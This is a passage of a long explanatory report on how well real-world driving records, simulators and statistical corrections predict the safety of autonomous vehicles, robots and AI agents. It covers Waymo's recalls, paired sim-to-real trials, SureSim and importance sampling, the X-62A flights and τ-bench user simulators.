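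Raifman himself agreed that Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a clear conclusion. The company says the same, and doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. Koopman estimates it would need about 2 billion miles. RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which Waymo has now almost reached, applied only to a record with no deaths.

### A fault that crash rates didn't show

In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Cummings suggested that a flawed software update might be responsible. Waymo didn't address that directly, but told Zipper that every major update goes through real-world testing and advanced simulation before release. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the company later recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through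 construction zones at speed.

Both faults were discovered in operation, after Waymo's own tests had failed to prevent them, which supports the case for real-world experience. But a stopped school bus is a foreseeable hazard that could have been included in a simulation. The public reports don't show whether Waymo simulated it badly, simulated it only with an earlier version of the software, or left it out.

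The crash statistics wouldn't have revealed the fault either. A car that passes a stopped bus usually hits no one, so the violation doesn't appear in them until a child is hit. This is one of Koopman's hot-spots, a serious danger to a particular group that a very good average hides. A useful record has to include violations and near misses as well as crashes. The federal road safety agency now plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them.

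### The circularity problem

A company can gather a record of unsupervised driving only after the supervisor is gone, so n is zero before the first unsupervised mile. The formula n/(n + m) then gives a probability of zero for every distance ahead. Any confidence in the first stage therefore has to come from outside the record.

After that, the clean miles already driven can justify driving more. With 1 million clean miles, the probability that the next 100,000 will also be clean is about 91%, and with 10 million, the same is true of the next million. A fleet can therefore expand in proportion to its experience without increasing the chance of a failure in the next step. Bishop and colleagues call a more careful version of this "confidence bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the company deploys in stages and uses conservative Bayesian inference to get a lower bound on the chance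 of completing a limited future period without a failure. The bound rises as clean miles accumulate.

Starting small also limits the harm if the first approval was a mistake. Suppose a new car is ten times as deadly as the average human driver. The chance of a death in its first 50,000 driverless miles is about 1 in 180, but over 100 million miles it would kill about 11 people. Meeting a minimum like California's proves almost nothing about deaths, but a company that has to stop and apply again after the first 50,000 miles can't reach 100 million without another approval.

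One objection is that people on the street bear the risk of this experiment without having agreed to it. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it assumes that the cars are safer, and nobody can yet know that from the record when the first supervisor gets out of the car.

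Before releasing each new version, Waymo judges it against a safety case rather than relying on its real-world record. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether the process worked. To support its claims about deaths, Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

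## How well does simulation predict what vehicles and robots do in the world?

Waymo's results for the Chandler crashes are only as reliable as its simulator's predictions. The most direct way to check a simulator is with paired trials, in which researchers run the same situation once in simulation and once in reality. They have done this with a full-size car on a test track and with small model cars indoors. In one experiment, roughly nine in ten simulated failures recurred in reality, in another five in eight did, and in a third none did.

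### Where a simulation departs from reality

In their mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts: the road and weather, the other road users, what the sensors pick up, the car's estimate of its own position, its steering and braking, and the computer that runs the driving software. Each part can be real or simulated. For example, engineers can drive a real car on an empty track and feed it virtual traffic.

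Any part of a simulation can be inaccurate. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, list possible reasons why a real car behaved differently from its simulated copy. GPS error may have put the real car in a slightly different starting position. The simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, may have returned fewer points than the real one. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The driving software also ran on different computers in the two settings, which can change its timing.

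These mismatches can create false confidence or false alarms, but some are due to chance. When Fremont and colleagues ran one test five times on the track, the car's minimum distance from the pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Repeated simulations of a single test also differed, even though the simulator was deterministic, because the driving software didn't respond the same way each time. Comparing one simulated run with one track run therefore can't show whether the simulator was wrong or the car's behaviour was unpredictable.

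### Repeating simulated failures on a real car

Fremont and colleagues tested a Lincoln sedan that ran Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied the pedestrian's start time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests.

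They then repeated two of the tests the car had failed in simulation and five it had passed, three of them borderline, on a track with a pedestrian dummy on a pulley. In eight runs of the failed tests, the real car was unsafe five times and hit the dummy once. In 15 runs of the passed tests, it was safe 14 times. In the other run, of a borderline test, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

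The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous situations, because unsafe behaviour on the track was about nine times as common in tests the car had failed in simulation as in tests it had passed. It would have been much less useful for estimating a failure rate. Suppose the car failed 20 of 1,000 tests in simulation and the same proportions held on the track. Then 12 or 13 of those 20 tests would be unsafe on the track, and so would one in 15 of the 980 it had passed, or about 65. The real failure rate would be nearly 8% instead of 2%, and most of the unsafe tests would be ones the car had passed in simulation.

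The figure of 65 is probably much too high, since it rests on one unsafe run and the researchers chose borderline tests. But even if only 2% of the simulated passes were unsafe in reality, that would add about 20 unsafe tests, more than the 12 or 13 that the simulator had found. When real failures are rare, a small rate of false passes can matter more than the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality.

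In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track, which let them run many more tests. Three neural networks steered the car while the researchers distorted its camera images with noise, blur, fog and other effects. They ran the same 285 tests on the real track and on a virtual copy, and scored each run by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early this happened. The scores matched in 58% of tests, were worse in reality in 27% and were worse in simulation in 15%.

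Two runs can both fail with different scores, so that 58% isn't the share of failures that recurred. The paper's other results imply that the car also failed in reality roughly nine in ten of the tests that it failed in simulation. But even a simulator that assigned failures at random would have a recurrence rate of about 72%, because the physical car failed 72% of all the tests. Of the 86 tests that the car passed in simulation, it failed 25 in reality.

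When the researchers added patterns designed to fool the networks, the simulator tended to make the car look less safe than it was, rather than safer. Of the 36 results, 16 were milder on the real track and none were worse. One network failed eight of its 12 tests in simulation and none in reality, perhaps because noise in real camera images disrupted the attack.

Stocco and colleagues trained a separate copy of each network for each setting, using images from that setting, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two copies rather than from the simulator.

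*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) avoided this problem by using the same driving software in both settings. It tested two systems on a small car that had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. One used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them.

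On the harder of two courses, the camera system failed all five simulated runs but none of the five real ones. The depth-sensor system passed all eight simulated runs but failed four of the eight real ones. In another room with an unfamiliar background, the camera system passed all three simulated runs and failed all three real ones. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the depth-sensor system's results. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the camera system's opposite results on the harder course.

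Across all the courses, five of 29 simulated runs failed (17%), as did seven of 29 real runs (24%). No combination of driving system and course failed in both simulation and reality, so comparing only the totals could make the simulator seem better than it was. Zhao and colleagues warn in their paper on scenario testing that real and simulated failure rates can be close even when the failures are very different.

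| Experiment | Simulated failures that recurred | Simulated passes that failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | 5 of 8 runs | 1 of 15 runs |
| Stocco and colleagues, model car, spoiled images | About 180 of 200 tests | 25 of 86 tests |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), model car | 0 of 5 runs | 7 of 24 runs |

All three experiments took place at low speed on closed courses, with research software that is now old, so these shares aren't estimates for the simulators that robotaxi companies use today. The experiments still show that a good result for one combination of simulator, car and hazard may not hold for another.

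### Why a realistic simulator can still give the wrong verdict

To find out why the depth-sensor system failed only in reality, the researchers in the 2025 experiment bypassed its obstacle detection and gave it the obstacles' true positions. It then passed all eight runs in both simulation and reality, so the real-world failures had come from perception. The simulated sensor data had been too clean to reveal the problem.

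The simulator's steering was much less accurate, but this mattered less. Given the same steering commands, the simulated car made left turns with a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. Yet once the driving system knew where the obstacles were, the real and simulated paths differed by only about 25 centimetres, probably because the system keeps correcting the car's course, which hides errors in the steering model. Improving the steering first would have fixed the largest visible error without correcting the test result.

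A mixture of real and virtual elements worked better. The researchers drove the real car and added virtual obstacles to its sensor data. This reproduced the number of failures in every condition they tested, including the four in eight that the pure simulation had missed. The method is promising for testing dangerous encounters because it doesn't require putting a real pedestrian in front of the car, but it loses much of simulation's speed because a physical car has to drive every run.

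According to Lambertenghi and colleagues' mapping, a difference between simulation and reality matters only if it changes the car's behaviour enough to alter the test result. More realistic images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, but a tiny timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car is only just braking in time.

Most research concentrates on the start of this chain. In 103 of the 235 studies, researchers only try to reduce the gap, in 56 they only measure it, and in 76 they do both. In 15 of the 103, they don't properly evaluate whether their method worked. Comparisons of sensor data or perception appear in 107 studies. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight report how often a system passed its tests or handed back control. There is therefore far more evidence about whether simulators resemble the real world than about whether test results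 in simulation hold there.

A recording of a real drive can show whether a simulated camera image looks right, but it can't show how the driver behind would have reacted if the car had braked a second earlier. To learn that, researchers need a physical test or a model of the other driver, which they would also have to check.

Some official tests deliberately leave out perception. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, lets manufacturers use idealised perception in parts of its virtual testing, alongside physical checks. This is reasonable for testing how a car brakes or steers once it has detected a hazard. But in the 2025 experiment, the depth-sensor system would have passed such a test every time on the harder course, where it failed half its real runs.

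More simulated runs don't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues separate the error in a simulated failure rate into chance, which shrinks as the number of runs grows, and the simulator's own bias, which doesn't. In their invented example, a car has near misses in 3.4% of 500 road scenarios but only 2.25% of 2,000 simulated ones. If the simulator's true rate is 2.25%, a million more runs would confirm that figure very precisely, and it would still be the wrong figure for the road. (Developers can correct for some of this bias if they have enough paired trials.)

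### What testers at driving companies report

Company testers describe similar difficulties. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The interviewees judged a simulator by its purpose. One good enough for testing how a car plans its path may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware delays. To test those, the companies connect real hardware to the simulation or use a whole vehicle.

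One interviewee described a gap that comes from the driving software rather than the simulated world. Engineers develop a driving model on powerful computers, then compress and convert it to run on the car's smaller computer, where it may behave differently or respond more slowly. If the simulation used the original model, it tested slightly different software from the version on the road. Teams deal with this by rerunning the simulations after conversion.

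None of the interviewees reported an established method for deciding when test scenarios are realistic or comprehensive enough. Some relied partly on engineering experience, and time and money also limited how much they tested. This is a problem for the credibility assessments in the new UN rules, because assessors have to decide whether a simulator is good enough to support a claim without a common industry test.

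The study can't show how widespread these practices are. Seven of the nine interviewees were people the researchers already knew or had met through earlier collaborations, and Song and colleagues didn't inspect the companies' tests. Testers who expect more scrutiny might also describe their procedures as more orderly than they are, though that possibility makes their admission that they have no agreed stopping point more believable.

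### Waymo's world model and reconstructed crashes

In February 2026, Waymo announced a new kind of simulator, a neural network "world model" built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's system for generating interactive environments. The model generates camera images and matching lidar data. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and traffic, or describe a scene in words. This lets them create events that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado.

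The announcement illustrated the model with example scenes and didn't report how often the model's test results match real ones. In their mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues cite it as a reason to check whether a scene still looks right from a viewpoint that no car recorded, whether other road users react plausibly, whether objects stay consistent over time, and whether the camera and lidar data agree. A model could match Waymo's recordings closely and still fail these checks once the simulated car left the recorded path.

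Waymo could check the model's predictions of common events against new drives that it hadn't used for training, but it would have almost nothing to compare with for a tornado. The model is therefore hardest to check in the situations where it adds most to road testing. Engineers can still use it to find faults in those situations, because they can investigate each failure, but little evidence would support a failure rate for driving through tornadoes.

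The Chandler study used an older and more limited method. Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. In the few crashes where the software made no difference, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind.

Waymo's later road record partly fits this pattern. At intersections, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes. This mildly supports the simulation, since a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, but most people would have predicted the same result without a simulator.

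The study's percentages, 100% for the driver who started the crash and 82% for the other, are much harder to check. At the national rate for human drivers, Waymo's 271 million miles would include only about three deaths, so the record is still too short to distinguish an 82% reduction from a much smaller one. Waymo also had to assume how the other people in each crash would have responded to a different driver.

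The 72 reconstructed crashes were also all fatal crashes between human drivers, so they include none that only a driverless car would cause. The software could avoid all of them and still drive past a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars later did. The reconstructions are evidence that the software avoids many typical human errors, but they can't show how many new kinds of error it introduces.

A better check would use Waymo's own collisions and near misses. The company could simulate the moments before each one with the same version of the software, without giving the simulator the outcome, and publish how often the simulator predicted what happened. The check would also have to include ordinary drives, to see how often the simulator predicted crashes that didn't occur. Waymo may already do something like this internally, but outsiders can't, because they don't have the driving logs.

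### Correct rankings, wrong failure rates

Robot researchers often summarise a simulator's accuracy with a correlation. They measure how often each of several policies (versions of the program that controls the robot) succeeds in simulation and in reality. The correlation is 1 if the two success rates form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

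Simulated and real success rates can be perfectly correlated without being equal. Suppose three robots drop an object in 1, 2 and 3 of every 1,000 simulated attempts, and in 10, 20 and 30 of every 1,000 real ones. The correlation is 1 and the simulator ranks the robots correctly, but each robot fails ten times as often in reality as in simulation.

The three steering networks in Stocco and colleagues' experiment are a real example. Each took 95 tests with spoiled images in each setting:

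| Network | Failed in simulation | Failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 60% | 69% |
| Chauffeur | 66% | 72% |
| Epoch | 81% | 76% |

The simulator ranked the networks correctly, and the correlation between the simulated and real rates is above 0.99. But the gap between the best and worst networks was 21 percentage points in simulation and only 6 in reality. The simulator also overrated two networks and underrated the third, so adding a fixed amount to each simulated rate wouldn't correct the errors. A developer could reasonably have used these results to choose DAVE-2, but not to state how often it would fail.

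A correlation from three points is very weak evidence, and robot studies often have only a few points. *DreamFAR* reports a correlation of 0.71 from six averages, two policies on each of three tasks. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.97, so the simulator might predict real performance very well or hardly at all.

The choice of policies can also make a simulator look more accurate than it is. If researchers include a barely trained policy and a fully trained one, even a crude simulator will probably distinguish them, and the large difference between them raises the correlation. A company deciding whether to release an update is usually comparing two good versions that differ slightly. A simulator validated on very different policies might not distinguish those, so the company needs paired trials of versions that differ about as little.

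### From simulated dogfights to supervised flight

The X-62A is a US Air Force F-16 modified so that software can fly it, with pilots on board ready to take over. The AI programs that have flown it came from a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In August 2020, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in one of the project's simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, an advantage it wouldn't have in the air.

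DARPA didn't treat this win as evidence that AI could fly a real fighter unsupervised. AI programs first flew the X-62A in December 2022, with safety pilots on board and against simulated opponents. Ryan Hefron, who managed the project, said the team met no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights, and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

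The X-62A then flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finally flew the two aircraft nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the safety pilots hadn't needed to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

Simulation helped the AI reach supervised flight, where pilots could limit the harm from its mistakes and engineers could correct the software. The flights are much weaker evidence for removing the pilots. Even if nobody had needed to intervene on any of the 21 flights, the true rate of needed interventions could still be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence. The software also changed so much over those flights that the early ones are little evidence of how the final version performs.

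## How can many simulated trials and a few real ones be combined?

Paired trials show how wrong a simulator is on average, and a tester can use that figure to correct the result of a much larger simulated test. A second technique, importance sampling, helps with failures that are too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. Both techniques can reduce the number of trials a tester needs, but they depend on information that can only come from the real world.

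### Correcting the simulated average

Statisticians call the first technique prediction-powered inference. It suits problems such as estimating the share of spiral galaxies when people have classified a few images and a computer model has classified over a million. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots and called their method SureSim. The tester takes four steps:

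1. Draw many situations at random from those the robot will meet in use, and run them all in simulation.
2. Choose a few of them at random and repeat those with the real robot.
3. For each repeated situation, subtract the simulated result from the real one.
4. Add the average of these differences to the average result of the other simulated trials.

As a formula:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ fⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

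The first term is the average result of the N situations that the tester ran only in simulation, where each fⱼ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This average is precise because N is large, but it may be biased. The second term, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average of Yᵢ − fᵢ over the n paired situations, where Yᵢ is the real result and fᵢ is the simulated one. It is negative if the simulator produces more successes than the real trials do. The simulator's bias enters the two terms with opposite signs, so it cancels out on average, however inaccurate the simulator is.

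Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 real trials and in 90 of the 100 matching simulated ones. In 10,000 further simulated trials, it succeeds 88% of the time. The simulator overstated the success rate by 10 percentage points in the matched trials, so subtracting 10 points from 88% gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

This estimate is lower than the 80% from the real trials because the 100 paired situations seem to have been slightly easier than usual. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 90% of them but only 88% of the larger set. The simulated trials therefore help correct for real situations that happen to be easier than usual.

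### How often the pairs must agree

The 78% is a better estimate than the 80% only if the simulated and real results agree often enough. The variance of a single real trial is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The difference between the two results in a pair can be −1, 0 or 1, and its variance is the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the average difference. With 14 disagreements, this variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. Since 0.13 is about 81% of 0.16, the tester needs about a fifth fewer real trials for the same precision.

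If the totals are still 80 and 90 but there are 24 disagreements, the variance is 0.24 − 0.10² = 0.23. The corrected estimate is then less precise than one from the real trials alone.

| | 14 disagreements | 24 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in both | 78 | 73 |
| Succeeded only in simulation | 12 | 17 |
| Succeeded only in reality | 2 | 7 |
| Failed in both | 8 | 3 |
| Variance of the paired difference | 0.13 | 0.23 |
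| Real trials alone that would be as precise | 122 | 69 |

In the second case, the tester would have done better to ignore the simulator, which would have helped only if there had been fewer than 17 disagreements. There were 24, hardly better than the 26 or so that these totals would produce if the simulated and real results were unrelated.

### Giving the simulator less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, limit this loss by multiplying the simulator's contribution by a weight, λ:

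estimate = real average + λ × (average of the further simulated trials − simulated average in the pairs)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 the simulated results have no effect. The best λ is roughly the covariance of the paired results divided by the variance of the simulated ones. With 14 disagreements it is about 0.66, which makes the estimate 78.7%. The 100 pairs then give as much precision as 133 real trials, instead of 122 with the original formula. With 24 disagreements the best λ falls to 0.11, and the pairs give about as much precision as 101 real trials, which is almost no gain but avoids the loss of precision, equivalent to 31 trials, under the original formula.

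These figures assume that the tester knows the best weight, but in practice the tester has to estimate it from the same few pairs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed results, weighting then helps only if the correlation between real and simulated results exceeds about 1/√(n − 2) for n pairs, which is 0.10 for 100 pairs. By this rough guide, the case with 24 disagreements falls just short, with a correlation of 0.08.

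The loss is small unless there are very few pairs. One version of the method uses half of the pairs to choose the weight for the other half, and then swaps them. With a useless simulator, this version raises the variance by 2% for 100 pairs but by 25% for ten. A tester who instead uses all the pairs both to choose the weight and to make the estimate gets margins of error that always look narrower than those from real trials alone, even when the estimate is worse.

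### What SureSim saved in practice

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. They also used up to about 2,100 objects from an online collection for extra simulated trials. Each analysis used 60 real trials or sets of trials, each paired with simulation. The robot could earn partial credit, for example if it grasped an object but failed to release it properly.

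The first control program had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. Real and simulated scores correlated at about 0.7. With 700 extra simulations, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1. SureSim reached this width with over 25% less hardware testing than real trials alone would have needed.

The second program was a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had fine-tuned on seven objects. With four starting positions for the object, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim saved over 20%.

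When the researchers left out the hardest of the four positions, the benefit disappeared, and no version of SureSim did better than real trials alone. For the other three positions, the robot's average scores were close, at 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation, but the correlation across individual trials was −0.05. The paired differences had about twice the variance of the real scores (0.029 against 0.014).

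This failure matters for decisions about autonomy because a system that is ready to work unsupervised should rarely fail. The simulator then has few real failures to predict, and the failures it predicts wrongly mostly add noise. A simulator that reduces the number of real trials needed by a fifth for a mediocre robot may not reduce it at all for a good one.

### Why more simulated trials soon stop helping

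In the example with 14 disagreements, the tester could run far more than 10,000 extra simulations, but it would hardly improve the unweighted estimate:

| Further simulated trials | Standard error, percentage points | Real trials alone that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 114 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 122 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 123 |

The simulated average is already very precise after 10,000 trials, so almost all the remaining uncertainty is in the correction, which rests on 100 pairs. Reducing the disagreements from 14 to 10, the minimum when the totals differ by 10, would make the same pairs as informative as 176 real trials. This would improve the estimate far more than running 990,000 extra simulations.

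Badithela and colleagues saw the same limit with the general-purpose program, where SureSim gained little more after about 500 extra simulations. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) makes the point about both bias correction and importance sampling. Simulated data are easy to produce and grow rapidly, but knowledge of real performance doesn't grow in proportion.

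Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the limit for a closely related method. With the best weight and unlimited simulation, the variance can fall at most to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between paired results. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves at most 25% of the real trials, and a correlation of 0.9 saves up to 81%. (This correlation is across situations for one system, whereas the robot studies described earlier correlated averages across several control programs.)

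Their two real-world experiments are near opposite ends of this range. In the first, they paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated versions and added 781 simulated drives. The real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and the estimate of the average distance was as precise as one from 807 real drives. Some of this agreement probably came from the simulator's design, because it reconstructed scenes from driving logs and would have copied the positions of the other cars. Average distance to the nearest vehicle is also much easier to estimate than a crash rate.

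In the second experiment, a four-legged robot tried to walk at commanded speeds. The correlation between simulated and real error over 200 pairs was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but used up 50 of the pairs, and the final variance was only about 6% lower than with real trials alone.

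Testers can sometimes bring simulated and real results into closer agreement without running more real trials. Badithela and colleagues gave the real and simulated robots the same random seed, so that random choices in the control program wouldn't cause differences between them. They also averaged the simulated results from 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square around each real one.

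### What the correction assumes

The correction is valid only if the paired situations are a random sample of those the system will meet in use. Suppose a robot does a fifth of its work at night, and its simulator overstates its success rate by 2 percentage points in daylight and 30 at night. The average error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 points. A company that runs all its real trials in the daytime would subtract only 2 points, so its estimate would be 5.6 points too high, and the margin of error wouldn't account for the mistake.

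Even the SureSim experiments met this condition only approximately. The extra simulated objects came from an online collection, unlike the real ones, and the researchers had removed those with no real counterpart. The general-purpose program averaged 0.82 in simulation on the real objects but 0.77 on the extra ones. The formula lowers the estimate by about 5 points to correct for this difference, as if the real objects were easier by chance. If the online collection's objects were harder because of their source, the adjustment is wrong. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that testers need much larger collections of real objects with matching 3D models.

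The system and its surroundings also have to stay the same. The pairs measure the gap between simulated and real results for one version of the software and one version of the simulator, so an update to either can make the correction obsolete. Luo and colleagues partly address this by using the old version's results in place of simulated ones. The tester still needs new real trials to learn how well the old results predict the new ones.

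### Why rare catastrophes strain the method

Suppose a company runs 1,000 paired trips and sees no serious crash in either setting. The average difference and its calculated variance are both zero. If the simulator shows one crash per 10 million trips, the corrected estimate will be the same, with a margin of error that looks tiny.

That precision is false because, by the rule of three, 1,000 pairs without a disagreement are compatible with the simulator missing a crash on up to 3 trips in 1,000. The real trips alone would have given the same bound, so the company can't safely claim any more with the simulator than without it.

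SureSim guards against false precision by using confidence intervals that are valid for small samples, but these would be too wide to be useful for a rare crash. Less cautious methods can fail without warning. Badithela and colleagues tested the method of Luo and colleagues on artificial data with a known answer and found that, in some cases, its intervals missed the true value more often than they should as the number of simulated trials grew.

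A company could measure something more common than deaths, such as how close the car comes to a pedestrian. It would learn more from each pair, but it would still have to show that fewer close calls mean fewer deaths.

### Importance sampling

As mentioned earlier, testers can oversample dangerous cases and weight the results back down, which statisticians call importance sampling. If a situation has probability p in normal traffic and the tester runs it with probability q, each result from it is weighted by p/q.

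Suppose a simulator's traffic model includes a hidden pedestrian at one crossing in 1,000. The car hits the pedestrian one time in ten and never fails otherwise, so it fails at one crossing in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the tester would expect one failure and could easily see none or three.

The tester now puts a hidden pedestrian in half the runs. About 5,000 of the 10,000 runs include one, and the car fails in about 500. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is:

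500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The answer is the same, but the standard error is only about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to match that precision.

The example is easy because the tester already knows what is dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that finds this out by simulating a batch of highway traffic, picking the runs with the narrowest margins, making similar traffic more likely in the next batch, and repeating. The program produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, a useful gain but much smaller than in the example. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use similar methods, and that scenarios with many variables are a key limitation.

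A bad choice of situations can make the estimate worse. Suppose low sun also occurs at one crossing in 1,000 and causes a failure one time in ten. The true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000. The tester concentrates on pedestrians and lets low sun fall to one run in 100,000, so each low-sun failure has a weight of 100. In 99% of tests with 10,000 runs, no such failure appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single failure pushes the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger when testers estimate how often a language model produces a rare harmful output.

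### What importance sampling inherits from the simulator

The weights correct only for the situations the tester deliberately made more common. As in the parked van example, the estimate is still wrong if the simulator has the wrong frequency of hidden pedestrians or the wrong chance of hitting them. A hazard that the traffic model leaves out contributes nothing to the estimate.

O'Kelly and colleagues accept this limit and write that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of road conditions and human driving "is estimable". They built their traffic model from videos of real highways. Such videos contain many ordinary lane changes but few of the events just before a serious crash, so the model is probably least reliable where the estimate depends on it most.

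Part of this problem doesn't arise with language models. A tester with access to a model's output probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular answer to a fixed prompt, so weighting the trials doesn't require a separate model of the world. The tester still needs real data on which prompts people send.

Searching for failures requires less knowledge than estimating their rate. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck's software in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the researchers added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors. One search method, which learned to choose harmful errors, caused a crash in about 95% of 300 runs, and another did so in about 3%.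 Neither figure estimates how often the truck would crash on real roads, because the methods were searching for failures. Weighting each crash by the probability of its errors would not be enough to estimate that rate, because the researchers assumed an upper limit on sensor error instead of using measurements from the truck.

### Using the simulator to choose the real trials

A tester can use the simulator only to decide where to run real trials, which avoids relying on its failure rate. Suppose the simulator marks 10% of situations as risky. The real robot fails in 20% of those and in 0.5% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 2.45%. If the tester runs 100 real trials in each group and weights the two measured failure rates by 10% and 90%, the 200 trials estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 420 random ones would.

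If the simulator marks the wrong situations as risky, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, as long as the 10% and 90% shares match real use and every situation has some chance of being selected. Real trials still can't measure an event as rare as a fatal crash, because even the risky situations would produce too few crashes.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further in searching for failures. Its program uses the results so far to predict where the target system will fail, correct the warnings from an easier-to-run system, and choose the next tests. Across driving and robot tasks, most of which used a second simulator or recorded data as the target, it found up to twice as many failures as the comparison methods. But because the program picks situations where it predicts failure, a tester can't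 simply include those results in SureSim's average as if they were a random sample.

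## Do simulated users and workplaces predict how AI agents perform in use?

Simulators for AI agents mostly have to imitate people. A customer-service agent spends much of its time finding out what a customer wants, so developers test it with a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. When researchers recently replaced the simulator with real people, the agents generally did worse.

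### How a simulated help desk works

Both of the main studies of user simulators rely on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test that imitates the help desks of an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and software tools for looking up orders, changing them and arranging returns. The agent can't see the simulated customer's instructions, and the customer can't see the database.

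In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct final state, which records only the return of the bottle. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent must pass both checks to get any credit.

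This scoring is fast and needs no human judge. But Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass even if it broke the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm. They also rewrote each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. Real customers are often vague about what they want, so the test leaves out part of the job.

An agent that works unsupervised has to succeed nearly every time, so τ-bench also measures consistency, as the chance that k attempts at the same task would all succeed. If an agent passes a task in c of n attempts, the estimate is:

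C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent passes a task in six of eight attempts, its estimated chance of passing is 75% for a single attempt and 15/28, or 54%, for two attempts in a row. The best agent in the original 2024 tests passed about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its chance of passing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

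These repeated attempts differ only in what the two language models happen to write. So an agent could look consistent because the simulated customers are all alike.

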